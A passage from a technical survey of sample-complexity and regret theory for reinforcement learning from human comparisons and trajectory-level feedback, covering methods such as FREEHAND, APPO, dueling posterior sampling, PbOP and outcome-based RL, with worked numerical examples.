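A person can also rank K answers at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward model as if each pair were a separate comparison. One can instead maximise the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the full ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights and lead to good policies when combined with pessimism. The full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance when there are many rankings. It also had the smaller error in simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, by a wider margin for K = 9. Their bound for finite N is worse for the full likelihood by a factor of K², but they think this is because their proof is loose.

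The full likelihood has a modest advantage over splitting each ranking into pairs. If all K answers are equally good, a standard variance calculation shows that splitting needs about 6% more rankings for the same accuracy when K = 4 and 14% more when K = 9. The dependence between pairs from one ranking matters more. In the same case, the six pairs from a ranking of four answers carry as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as about 12. A learner that treated every pair as independent would make its confidence set too small, and pessimism only works if the set contains the truth.

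### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any function class and to whole trajectories. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, receives the comparisons, a slack ζ, a reference distribution μ over trajectories and, in the basic version, the true transition probabilities. It then takes three steps:

1. Find the reward function r̂ in the class that makes the recorded answers most likely.
2. Form the set R of all reward functions in the class whose log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of r̂.
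3. Return the policy π̂ that maximises the minimum, over all r in R, of E_π[r(τ)] − E_μ[r(τ)].

The confidence set in step 2 contains every reward function under which the recorded answers are at most e^ζ times less likely than under r̂. The slack ζ is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the class's bracketing number to δ, which is large enough to keep the true reward in the set with high probability. Step 3 searches over policies with memory because the reward may depend on the whole trajectory.

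The term E_μ[r(τ)] is there because comparisons reveal only differences in return. Suppose people have compared trajectories A and B many times but have never seen trajectory X. Two candidate reward functions remain, and the first is the true one.

| Trajectory | Return under the first | Return under the second | Worst return | Worst lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
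| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Both functions give A a return 0.3 higher than B's, so more comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish the two functions. A learner that maximizes the worst-case return picks X, which nobody has tested and whose true return is 0.4 lower than A's. The second function gives A a low return only because it lowers the returns of A and B by the same amount, which the comparisons cannot detect. Subtracting B's return removes this shift, and the learner then picks A. The vector v serves the same purpose in the linear method.

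Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of the recorded trajectories as the reference. With high probability, the learned policy is at least as good on average as the behaviour in the data, even when the data are too poor to find a much better policy.

### What the bound requires

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a target policy, usually the best one. For each reward function in the class, take its error in the target policy's lead over the reference, and divide it by its typical error in the return differences of recorded pairs. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio, or zero if all the ratios are negative. Theorem 1 states that FREEHAND comes within ε of the target policy if N is of order

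C² κ² log(class size) / ε²

where the class size is the bracketing number at scale 1/N and the formula leaves out log(1/δ). Returns lie between 0 and r_max. The proof first shows that every function left in R predicts the answers' probabilities with a mean squared error of order log(class size)/N. Dividing by the smallest slope of the link function turns errors in probability into errors in return, which adds the factor κ². The coefficient C then carries the error over from the recorded pairs to the target policy. For linear rewards the logarithm is about d, and the theorem gives Zhu and colleagues' guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

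If the reference is the distribution of the recorded trajectories, C² is at most the per-trajectory concentrability and can be far smaller. In the earlier example, with 20 coin-toss actions and a target policy that always takes the first action, the per-trajectory concentrability is about a million. If the return is a sum over steps, with a separate unknown weight on the first action at each step, then d = 20 and C² is only 10, because the independent tosses provide information about each step separately.

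The table below gives the N needed in this example for an error of one tenth of the return range, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column replaces κ² with κ, the dependence that standard statistics gives for a single pair.

| Returns between | ε | κ | N from the theorem | N with κ in place of κ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0.5 | 150 | 18 million | 120,000 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | 22,000 | 97 billion | 4.4 million |

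At four seconds per answer, 18 million comparisons take about 20,000 hours, and 97 billion are infeasible. The number actually needed is probably much lower. If the first action is worth 0.5 more than the second at every step, returns range from 0 to 10, but two recorded trajectories typically differ by only about 1.6. The inverse slope of the link function is about 7 at that difference, but the theorem uses 22,000 for every comparison, which is the value at a difference of 10.

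If the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also fits them by maximum likelihood, builds a confidence set for them and takes the minimum over both sets. The bound on the shortfall then has a second term, of order

H · r_max · C_P · √(log(number of transition models)/N)

where C_P measures per-step coverage and is never more than the per-step concentrability. This term does not contain κ, because the data show the transitions directly. With H = 20 and an error of a tenth of the return range, it requires N of order 40,000 · C_P² times the logarithm. That may still be a lot for a complicated environment, but recorded behaviour without any human answers can supply this information.

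### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Pessimism is harder to apply when people compare two actions in the same state and judge them by Q⋆. Zhu and colleagues point out that these comparisons give a confidence set for Q⋆, but a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of every policy it considers. They could prove a guarantee only for data that cover all directions well.

Zhan and colleagues do not use pessimism here. Their version for comparisons between actions fits the optimal advantage A⋆ by maximum likelihood at every step and takes the action with the highest estimate. This plain method fails in the counterexample, so its guarantee needs assumptions that exclude such cases. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and every action in those states. Data collectors can often cover every action by choosing one of the two compared actions at random.

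Near ties must also be rare. For each action a and step h, let the gap be Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) − Q⋆(s, a) in the states that the best policy visits. The margin assumption is that, for every α > 0,

P(0 < gap < α) ≤ (α/α₀)^β

for some positive constants α₀ and β. Exact ties do no harm, since either action is then optimal. The bound on the shortfall shrinks like N^(−β/(β+2)), so the number of comparisons needed is of order 1/ε³ for β = 1 and 1/ε² for β = 2. If every nonzero gap exceeds some fixed size, β is infinite and the order is 1/ε. Small estimation errors then change no decisions, and the learner picks a wrong action only in the few states where its estimate is far off.

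The bound on the shortfall is also proportional to the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and β = 2, this factor multiplies the required N by 10¹⁰. The result is therefore more useful for a robot with a few possible moves than for a language model, even though κ is usually much smaller for actions than for trajectories.

### Solving the max–min problem

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general. For each policy, the learner would have to find the worst reward function among all networks that fit the answers well enough. For practical use, they propose replacing the confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit badly, then alternating gradient steps for the policy and the reward. They do not prove that this finds the solution.

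Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, APPO. In each round, the reward model minimises

the policy's lead over the recorded behaviour + λ · (average disagreement with r̂)

and the policy then shifts towards actions that look good under the new model. The disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two models' predicted return gaps on pairs of recorded trajectories. The choice of penalty matters, because Kang and Oh's guarantee does not hold if the loss in likelihood takes its place with a fixed weight. To avoid simulating every new policy, the full algorithm learns a value function in place of the reward.

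According to Kang and Oh, APPO is the first computationally efficient offline method with a bound on the number of samples. Each round consists of standard optimisation problems, although these may not be solved exactly when neural networks are used. On continuous control tasks, APPO did about as well as the best existing methods. Its bound still requires the per-trajectory concentrability to be finite.

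In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid the max–min problem by writing each comparison as a linear constraint on the reward. A linear program can then find a suitable reward efficiently, without a link function or any other model of the rater. They give an example in which this approach finds the best policy and maximum likelihood does not. Their analysis covers finite sets of states and actions, so it does not yet solve the problem for images or text.

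### Coverage that the data cannot confirm

The coefficient C depends on the true reward and, if the target is the best policy, on that policy too. Both are unknown, so the learner cannot calculate how far π̂ is from the best policy. But if the true reward lies in R, the minimum in step 3 is a lower bound on π̂'s true lead over the reference. A clearly positive minimum is evidence of an improvement on the recorded behaviour, provided that realizability holds and the slack is large enough.

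Later guarantees require less coverage. For the Bradley–Terry model, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound that depends on a single policy's per-step concentrability instead of its per-trajectory concentrability. Zhan and colleagues had proved that per-step coverage is not enough in general, so the bound needs further conditions, including one on how well the comparisons identify the returns.

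Sometimes the trajectories are fixed but people can still answer new questions about them. *OPRIDE* (2026) keeps a confidence set for the return and a set of policies that do well under pessimistic value estimates. It then selects the two policies whose values vary most across the remaining reward functions and collects comparisons between them. This makes better use of the recorded trajectories but cannot make up for missing ones.

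The need for pessimism itself depends on the objective. In language-model training, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, so the learner maximises

E[r] − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the two policies differ, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. For this objective with H = 1 and rewards in [0, 1], Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that plain maximum likelihood is enough. Whatever the reward function, the best penalised policy makes no answer more than e^η times as likely as π₀ does, or less than e^(−η) times as likely. Data that cover one such policy therefore cover all the others up to a factor of e^(2η), which leaves no neglected answer for the learner to overrate and then always choose. The number of comparisons is also only of order 1/ε,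 because the shortfall grows with the square of the error in the reward.

That shortfall is measured against the best penalised policy, which may be much worse than the best policy without a penalty. The factor e^η is small at η = 1 but about 22,000 at η = 10. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that a pessimistic method replaces such exponential factors with a polynomial in η, so pessimism can still greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed when the penalty is weak. For problems with several steps and random transitions, *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary when the temperature, which sets the strength of the penalty, is large.

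## Exploring with comparisons between trajectories

An agent that runs its own episodes can try behaviour that doesn't appear in any recorded trajectory. In the usual online setting, the agent picks two policies in each episode, runs each once and shows a person the two trajectories. The person's choice between them is the only feedback. Both policies count towards the regret, so running a poor policy just to explore adds to it.

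### Why optimism about values does not carry over

When rewards are visible, agents usually explore by overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, for example, adds a bonus to the Q-value of any action it has rarely tried in similar states, and the Bellman equation passes the bonus back to earlier states. The agent then heads for the unfamiliar part of the environment until the bonus shrinks.

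This requires a reward at every step. As Xu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), comparisons don't allow an unbiased estimate of even a small table of Q-values, because they don't determine the reward's absolute level. Comparing against a fixed reference trajectory removes that ambiguity. But if people judge a trajectory as a whole, there is no Q-function of the current state for the agent to add a bonus to.

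Another problem is that the agent incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only about the difference between them, as Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent runs its most promising policy twice. The two trajectories are identical, so the preference between them is random, and the agent incurs any regret twice while learning nothing about the reward. Standard proofs for linear rewards fail here because they rely on each trial making the agent more certain about what it tried. The agent therefore needs to compare two policies that could both be good and that differ in some respect it is still unsure about.

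### Guarantees for small state spaces

Dueling posterior sampling gets such pairs by random sampling. The method keeps one probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the reward of every state and action. In each episode, it independently draws two complete environments from these distributions and computes the best policy for each. While the distributions are wide, the two environments usually differ, and so do the policies. As the distributions narrow, both policies approach the best policy for the true environment.

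To learn rewards from answers, the method counts how often each trajectory visits each of the SA pairs of state and action, and regresses the answers on the difference between the two lists of counts. The theory assumes a linear link function, under which the probability of an answer is 1/2 plus the difference in return. Returns can then differ by at most 1/2, and no large κ appears. Novoseller and colleagues prove that the regret, averaged over environments drawn from the agent's initial distributions, eventually grows no faster than

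S√(2AT log A)

where T = 2HK is the number of steps taken in K episodes. The proof divides the squared regret of an episode by the information that the episode provides about which policy is best. In the limit this ratio is at most SA/2. Since there are no more than A^(SH) deterministic policies, the agent can only ever gain SH log A units of information, which limits the total regret.

The bound is asymptotic because it holds only once the sampled transition probabilities are close to the true ones, and the proof doesn't limit how long that takes. Novoseller and colleagues expect it to be quick, since the agent observes every transition. Xu and colleagues object that it could take time exponential in H. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a finite-time Bayesian bound for a learner that starts from recorded comparisons, but this bound still grows with S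 and A. In simulations with up to 100 states, dueling posterior sampling was competitive with a similar method that was given every reward. On one task with six states, most versions of dueling posterior sampling did best when the answers were slightly noisy, because near-perfect answers made it harder to leave a mediocre policy that was easy to find.

Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time guarantee. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a dueling bandit whose options are the A actions. The agent goes to state s, takes action a and follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps. In another episode, it returns to s and does the same with a different action. A human then says which of the two partial trajectories is better. To learn how to reach s, the agent uses an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else.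 Because the agent observes this reward, a standard algorithm can learn the way without human answers.

With values in [0, 1] and S counting the states of all H steps together, the algorithm needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, against a lower bound of SA/ε². For a problem of the thermostat's size, with 60 readings at each of 20 steps, S is 1,200. At ε = 0.1 the two formulas give 96 million and 240,000 comparisons. The number of episodes is of order

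H²S²A/ε³ + H²S⁴A/ε

A variant reduces the first term to HS²A/ε² but also needs that many comparisons. Xu and colleagues compare only the first terms with earlier results, since the second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks. For the thermostat, though, the second term is about 10¹⁶ and the first about 10¹². The algorithm performs far better in practice. On a 4 × 4 grid with nearly error-free answers, it almost always found the best route with at most eight episodes per state.

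The guarantee also assumes that a policy with a higher value wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin proportional to the difference in value. This assumption can fail when returns are random. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A rater who makes no errors prefers a policy that always returns 0.01 in 90% of comparisons, although its value is only a tenth as high. Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one policy returns 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, a second returns 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and a third returns 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The same rater prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 5/9.

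### Keeping the policies that might be best

Pacchiano and colleagues replace the table of rewards with d features of the whole trajectory, so that the return is w⋆ · φ(τ), and use the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm applies optimism to pairs of policies. A policy π remains a candidate if, for every other policy π′,

(φ(π) − φ(π′)) · w + γ · u(π, π′) ≥ 0

Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, w is the current estimate of w⋆, and u measures how little earlier comparisons reveal about the difference between the two policies. The multiplier γ is large enough that, with high probability, the best policy stays among the candidates. The agent then runs the pair of candidates with the largest u.

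Suppose the agent estimates that policy A is better than B by 0.2 ± 0.3 and better than C by 1.0 ± 0.4, and that B is better than C by 0.8 ± 0.5. It eliminates C because A is better by at least 0.6, but keeps B because B could still be better than A by 0.1. The agent therefore compares A with B, although it is less sure of the difference between B and C.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret after K episodes is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

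(κ√d + W√(κB) + BW√d) · √(dK)

where B is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector and W the greatest length of w⋆. Regret here is the shortfall in return, averaged over the two policies of an episode, and returns lie between −BW and BW. For large κ the bound is about κd√K. It contains neither S nor A, because an agent that knows the transitions can calculate φ(π) for any policy. The horizon matters only through B, which can grow in proportion to H if the features add up over the steps.

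With unknown transitions the bound becomes

κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2) · S√(AdK)

(Both bounds come from the paper's theorems because its abstract gives different ones. The S in the abstract's bound for known transitions seems to be the limit on the weights rather than the number of states.) The agent now estimates the transitions by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, so the bound depends explicitly on the number of states. For the last term alone to average less than ε per episode, K must reach about H³S²Ad/ε². The d features therefore make the reward manageable to learn in a large space, but they don't make the transitions any easier to learn.

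### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

Chen and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop*, use function classes for both parts. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), needs no reward function at all. It learns a preference function T(τ, τ′), the probability that a person prefers τ to τ′. Each episode has five steps:

1. **Fit the preferences.** The agent finds the function T̂ in its class with the smallest squared error on the answers so far, coded as 0 or 1.
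2. **Fit the transitions.** For each visited state and action, the agent picks a function V of the next state and fits a model that predicts its average. With visible rewards, V would be the current value estimate. PbOP has no such estimate, so it picks the V about which the models still in play disagree most.
3. **Form confidence sets.** The agent keeps every preference function whose squared differences from T̂, summed over the pairs already compared, stay below a threshold. It does the same for transition models. The largest disagreement within the first set about a pair of trajectories is that pair's preference bonus. Each trajectory also has a transition bonus, which adds up the disagreement of the second set over its steps.
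4. **Keep the candidates.** A policy stays if its estimated probability of winning, plus the bonuses, is at least 1/2 against every other policy.
5. **Choose the pair.** Among the candidates, the agent runs the two policies with the largest expected total bonus.

The last two steps together limit the regret. Let πₖ be one of the two policies in episode k. Because πₖ is a candidate, the estimated probability that π⋆ beats it exceeds 1/2 by at most the bonus for πₖ and π⋆. The error in this estimate is also at most that bonus, so the true probability exceeds 1/2 by at most twice the bonus. With high probability π⋆ is a candidate too, so the agent could have compared πₖ with π⋆. It chose a pair with at least as large a bonus, so its regret is at most a constant times the bonus of the pair it observed. A large bonus means that earlier observations may predict the new one poorly, and the eluder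 dimension limits how often that can happen.

The resulting regret bound, up to logarithms, is

√(d_P · H · K · log N_P) + √(d_T · K · log N_T)

where d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers, all at scale 1/K. The sizes of the state and action spaces do not appear. (Later bounds use coverability in place of the eluder dimension.)

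In the linear case, the transitions are a mixture of d_P known models and the preference function is linear in d_T features. The bound is then

d_P√(HK) + d_T√K

With ten of each and H = 20, reaching an average regret of 0.05 per episode takes about 1.2 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and every episode requires a human answer. A linear preference function also avoids κ. For the Bradley–Terry model, the squared factor in the known bound on the eluder dimension multiplies the second term by κ/4, which is about 5,500 if returns can differ by up to 10.

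PbOP measures regret by how often a policy loses to π⋆, which it defines as a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. This policy may not have the highest average return. Suppose one policy always returns 1 and another returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The second has twice the average return, but under the Bradley–Terry model it loses 58% of the comparisons, so PbOP would choose the first. The two criteria agree if the probability of winning rises in proportion to the difference in return.

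Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm to n policies per episode, with an answer for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten trajectories yield five answers if the person compares them in separate pairs, but 45 if the person compares each with all the others. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term of the regret bound shrinks by a factor of √n, while the transition term stays the same. The average regret for a given number of answers stays at about the same order, so the extension helps when trajectories are harder to obtain than human answers, as is often the case with real robots. The extension does not cover feedback given as a single ranking of all n trajectories.

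### A lower bound and a missing factor of √H

To show that PbOP is close to the best possible, Chen and colleagues relate comparisons to an older problem, in which each trajectory receives one good/bad bit. Let g(τ) be the probability that the bit is "good". Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can also solve this problem. The agent runs the two policies that the algorithm proposes and collects one bit for each trajectory. If only one bit is "good", that trajectory counts as preferred. If the bits agree, the agent tosses a coin. The first trajectory then wins with probability

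(1 + g(τ₁) − g(τ₂))/2

For g-values of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 0.65. The simulated answers follow a linear preference function, and a policy's regret in the comparison problem is half its regret in the original problem. So if no algorithm can learn quickly from good/bad bits, none can learn quickly from comparisons either.

Two known results show that learning from the bits is slow. Even an agent that sees every reward must incur regret of order d_P√K to learn a mixture of d_P transition models. And if each trajectory is simply one option with d_T features, the problem contains a linear bandit, for which the minimum is of order d_T√K. Together they give a lower bound of

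(d_P + d_T)√K

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of √H in the transition term. For H = 20, this is a factor of about 4.5 in regret, but 20 in the number of episodes needed for the same accuracy. The reward scale matters when comparing these bounds with other results. The source that Chen and colleagues use for the transition term proves a lower bound of d_P√(H³K), for total rewards of up to H and transitions that change from step to step. Rescaling the total reward to [0, 1] removes a factor of H, and the remaining √H disappears because PbOP assumes the same transitions at every step.

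Chen and colleagues suspect that their upper bound is the loose one, and that a finer analysis using the variance of the outcomes could tighten it. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) shows that regret need not grow with the horizon in small problems where rewards are visible and total at most 1. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to do the same for comparisons. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) state upper and lower bounds that match in the number of episodes, the number of raters and the raters' total bias, but do not claim that they match in the horizon. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of order √(κd³K) for an algorithm that explores by adding random noise. This bound grows more slowly with κ than κd√K does,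 but faster with d.

### From PbOP to Thompson sampling

Running PbOP as written is infeasible, because the agent must compare every policy with every other to find the candidates, and policies may depend on the whole history. Even with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are more than 10^480,000 such policies. Working backwards with the Bellman equation does not shorten the search, because the preference bonus depends on a pair of complete trajectories and does not split into steps. Calculating even one transition bonus requires a search over all functions V of the next state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for efficient algorithms under stronger assumptions. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for linear models.

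*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses random draws, as dueling posterior sampling does, but for large function classes. In each episode the agent draws one Q-function from a distribution based on all the answers so far. It runs the policy that takes the action with the highest drawn Q-value and compares the result with a run of the previous episode's policy, so it doesn't need to search over pairs of policies. Using the previous policy as the opponent adds little regret, because each policy is counted only twice, once when it is new and once in the next episode.

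With step-wise rewards in [0, 1] and returns of up to H, Feng and Fu state a regret bound of order

κH√(d · K · log(HN/δ))

where N is the bracketing number of the function class. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which counts surprises about how far a Q-function is from satisfying the Bellman equation, averaged over the states that a policy visits. For linear Q-functions it is about the number of features. The bound is Bayesian, so it averages over rewards drawn from the agent's initial distribution and does not protect against a true reward that the distribution makes very unlikely.

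Several conditions limit the method in practice. Drawing exactly from the distribution over Q-functions is the computational bottleneck, and Feng and Fu note that approximate draws can work as well in experiments but have no guarantee. Recovering rewards from a Q-function requires the transition probabilities, which the main analysis assumes are known. When they are unknown, Feng and Fu propose estimating them by counting visits, but in a game with 28,224-dimensional screens the agent seldom sees exactly the same state twice. The function class must also contain every mixture that the distribution might produce. Linear classes meet this condition, but for a general finite class Feng and Fu concede that the bound may grow linearly in K, in which case it guarantees nothing.

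The paper also gives κ = 2 for the logistic link, although κ grows like e^H when returns can reach H.

One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It bounds the error of the Q-function at single state-action pairs as though each answer depended on one such value, but each answer depends on the difference between two returns. Comparisons do not determine the level of the reward, so they cannot make that error small on their own. The proof seems to need a further assumption that fixes this level, such as a state-action pair whose reward is known to be zero.

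## The cost of one judgement for a whole trajectory

An agent with step-wise rewards receives H numbers per episode. A rater who judges whole trajectories supplies only one score per trajectory, or one comparison per pair. The first theorems about this loss of information concern rewards with a simple form. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021), give the learner only the sum of the rewards in each episode. With a table of states, the learner can regress this sum on the trajectory's visit counts, much as dueling posterior sampling does with comparisons. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), provide only a good/bad bit at the end of the episode. Chen, Jia and colleagues point out in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such results rely on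 well-behaved reward functions, mostly linear ones, and they study rewards and values from general function classes.

The bounds below omit constants and logarithms, and are for returns between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another scale. For returns up to H, ε becomes ε/H, which multiplies the number of episodes by H².

### Why fitting the reward first can trap the learner

With step-wise rewards, a learner can check a candidate value function against the Bellman equation at every step. With one score per episode, the reward term in that equation is missing. The natural remedy is to fit a reward function to the scores, fill in the missing rewards and run a standard algorithm. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an example with two steps in which this fails forever. The first action makes no difference. At the second step the agent chooses a or b, and the learner's class contains two reward functions:

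| | Step 1 | Step 2, action a | Step 2, action b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent takes b, both functions predict the score of 0.39 exactly. If the fitting procedure returns the wrong one, b looks better than a, so the agent takes b again and never sees the score that would expose the mistake. Optimism about values doesn't help, because the agent considers only value functions that roughly agree with the fitted rewards, and the most favourable of those also lead it to take b.

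The loss is only 0.01 per episode, and the example assumes that the procedure always resolves the tie the wrong way. Trying *a* just once by accident would end the trap, because the score would be 0.40 instead of 0.38. Deep learning systems routinely fit the reward first, and the randomness in their policies probably gets them out of many such traps, but no theorem guarantees that it always will.

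### Choosing rewards and values together

The algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues avoids the trap by being optimistic about the rewards as well. In each round it picks the value function f and the reward function R that maximise

λ · (value of the start under f) − Bellman loss(f, R) − reward loss(R)

The reward loss is the sum of squared differences between the observed scores and the totals R predicts. The Bellman loss measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation when R supplies the rewards, with a correction for the randomness of the transitions. The weight λ sets how much a high predicted value counts relative to a good fit.

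In the example, the true rewards and the wrong rewards, each with their own value function, fit every past episode equally well. The true rewards give a predicted value of 0.40 and the wrong ones only 0.39, so the algorithm picks the true rewards and tries a. The resulting score of 0.40 then rules out the wrong rewards.

The agent runs the resulting policy for H episodes per round. In episode h, it follows the policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Episodes that switch after h − 1 steps and episodes that switch after h steps differ only in which policy chose the action at step h. The difference between their average scores therefore measures that action's contribution, which a single score for the whole trajectory does not isolate.

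The algorithm needs about C·d·H²/ε² rounds, and therefore

C·d·H³/ε² episodes

where C is the coverability and d is the logarithm of the size of the function classes. This is H times the bound that Xie and colleagues proved for step-wise rewards. With C = d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 80 million and 4 million episodes. Both assume realizability and Bellman completeness, and completeness must now hold for every reward function in the class. Neither algorithm is practical for neural networks as written, because the correction in the Bellman loss turns each round into a max–min problem.

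### A simpler method for deterministic transitions

If each action leads to exactly one next state, the Bellman equation holds along every single trajectory and not just on average. The reward at step h is then Q⋆(sₕ, aₕ) − V⋆(sₕ₊₁), so

r(τ) = Σₕ [Qₕ⋆(sₕ, aₕ) − Vₕ₊₁⋆(sₕ₊₁)]

A learner can therefore fit a Q-function directly to the scores, without a reward function. In the trap example, the true Q-function assigns 0.40 to the first step. At the second step, it assigns 0.20 to action a and 0.19 to action b. The predicted score for a trajectory that ends in b is 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39, which is correct.

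The second algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues picks the Q-function that best combines a high starting value with a good fit to past scores. It runs one episode per round, solves a plain maximisation problem and needs realizability but not Bellman completeness. Its bound is C′·d·H⁴/ε² episodes, where C′ is the coverability for each possible starting state, averaged over those states, and is at least as large as C. This simpler algorithm's bound is worse than the first's by at least a factor of H, though the gap may reflect the proof more than the algorithm. Text generation has deterministic transitions, but its coverability is very large unless the policy class is small.

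### Comparisons in place of scores

The first algorithm needs two changes to learn from comparisons. It replaces the squared reward loss with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it subtracts the reference policy's estimated return from the promised value, for the same reason that FREEHAND subtracts a reference. For every episode in a round, the algorithm now also runs the reference policy once, and a person compares the two trajectories.

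Chen, Jia and colleagues describe the result as equally efficient, since the number of comparisons is again of order C·d·H³/ε². However, the theorem leaves out a factor that depends on how reliable the rater is. If the link function is σ(βx), the constant in the proof is 4e^(2β)/β², which is of order κ². This constant is about 30 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for β = 20. The standard logistic link gives β = 20 for a 20-step game with up to one point per step.

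The reference policy also produces half of all trajectories, however much the agent has learned. If the reference policy is poor, regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even though the method can find a good policy. PbOP keeps regret low by running two promising policies and comparing them.

### A problem that only step-wise rewards make easy

An extra factor of H is a moderate price. Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a problem with two steps and known transitions in which the price is exponential. The agent first picks one of M directions, each a vector a of length 1 in d dimensions, and moves to a state that records its choice. One of the directions, v, is the target. The rewards are

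step 1: (1 + a·v + max(a·v − 2/3, 0))/3

step 2: (1 − a·v)/3

Any two of the directions have an inner product of at most 2/3, so the term with the maximum is zero unless a = v. The second reward is linear in v, so a learner that observes it can try different directions and work out v much as it would solve d noisy linear equations. About d²/ε² episodes are enough.

The two a·v terms cancel in the total. The expected score is 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one, so the learner can't use the score of a wrong guess to get closer to v. It has to try the directions one by one, and in d dimensions there can be about 1.5^(d/2) of them. For d = 200 that is 4 × 10¹⁷, while d²/ε² is 4 million at ε = 0.1.

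Each step's reward is a generalized linear function whose slope varies by at most a factor of two, so its eluder dimension is about d. The sum of these rewards is a constant plus one ReLU unit, and Li, Foster and colleagues had shown that the eluder dimension of such functions grows exponentially. A reward class can therefore be easy to learn from per-step rewards but infeasible to learn from their total. Rewards that are linear in known features avoid this problem because their sum is also linear.

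The upper bound of C·d·H³/ε² still holds here, but it is just as large, because the agent can go straight to any of the M states and the coverability is therefore at least M. Step-wise rewards make the problem easy because the learner can use the shape of the reward function to rule out directions it has never tried. The upper bound for single scores does not use that shape and relies instead on the agent having few situations to reach. Comparisons would be no better than scores in this problem, since under the Bradley–Terry model the answers depend only on each trajectory's total reward. The exact cancellation is contrived, but a milder version could occur wherever early rewards are later taken back, as with a deposit.

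### Recorded data that cover every step but not every combination

With a fixed data set, trajectory feedback can increase the coverage that the learner needs. When per-step concentrability is C, per-trajectory concentrability can be C^H. In the earlier coin-toss example, C = 2 and H = 20, which gives 1,048,576. FREEHAND's guarantee depends on per-trajectory concentrability in the worst case, so it matters a great deal whether per-step coverage is enough.

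Zhan and colleagues prove that in general it is not. Their example has a single state and two actions, a and b, and only the last two steps matter. Half of the recorded trajectories end in a, b and the other half in b, a. There are two possible reward functions:

| Last two actions | In the data | Return if a earns 1 | Return if b earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | half | 1 | 1 |
| b, a | half | 1 | 1 |
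| a, a | never | 2 | 0 |
| b, b | never | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears in half of the data at both steps, so the per-step concentrability is 2. But every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both reward functions, so either trajectory in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred, and even exact scores would not distinguish the two functions. The learner's shortfalls under the two reward functions always add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 out of a possible 2 under one of them, however many comparisons it has.

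A second lower bound, from Zhan and colleagues, applies to rewards that are not sums over steps. In this setting, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the per-trajectory concentrability divided by ε². In their hard case, one sequence of actions has a slightly different return from all others, so only comparisons that include it provide any information.

### Why per-step coverage can be enough

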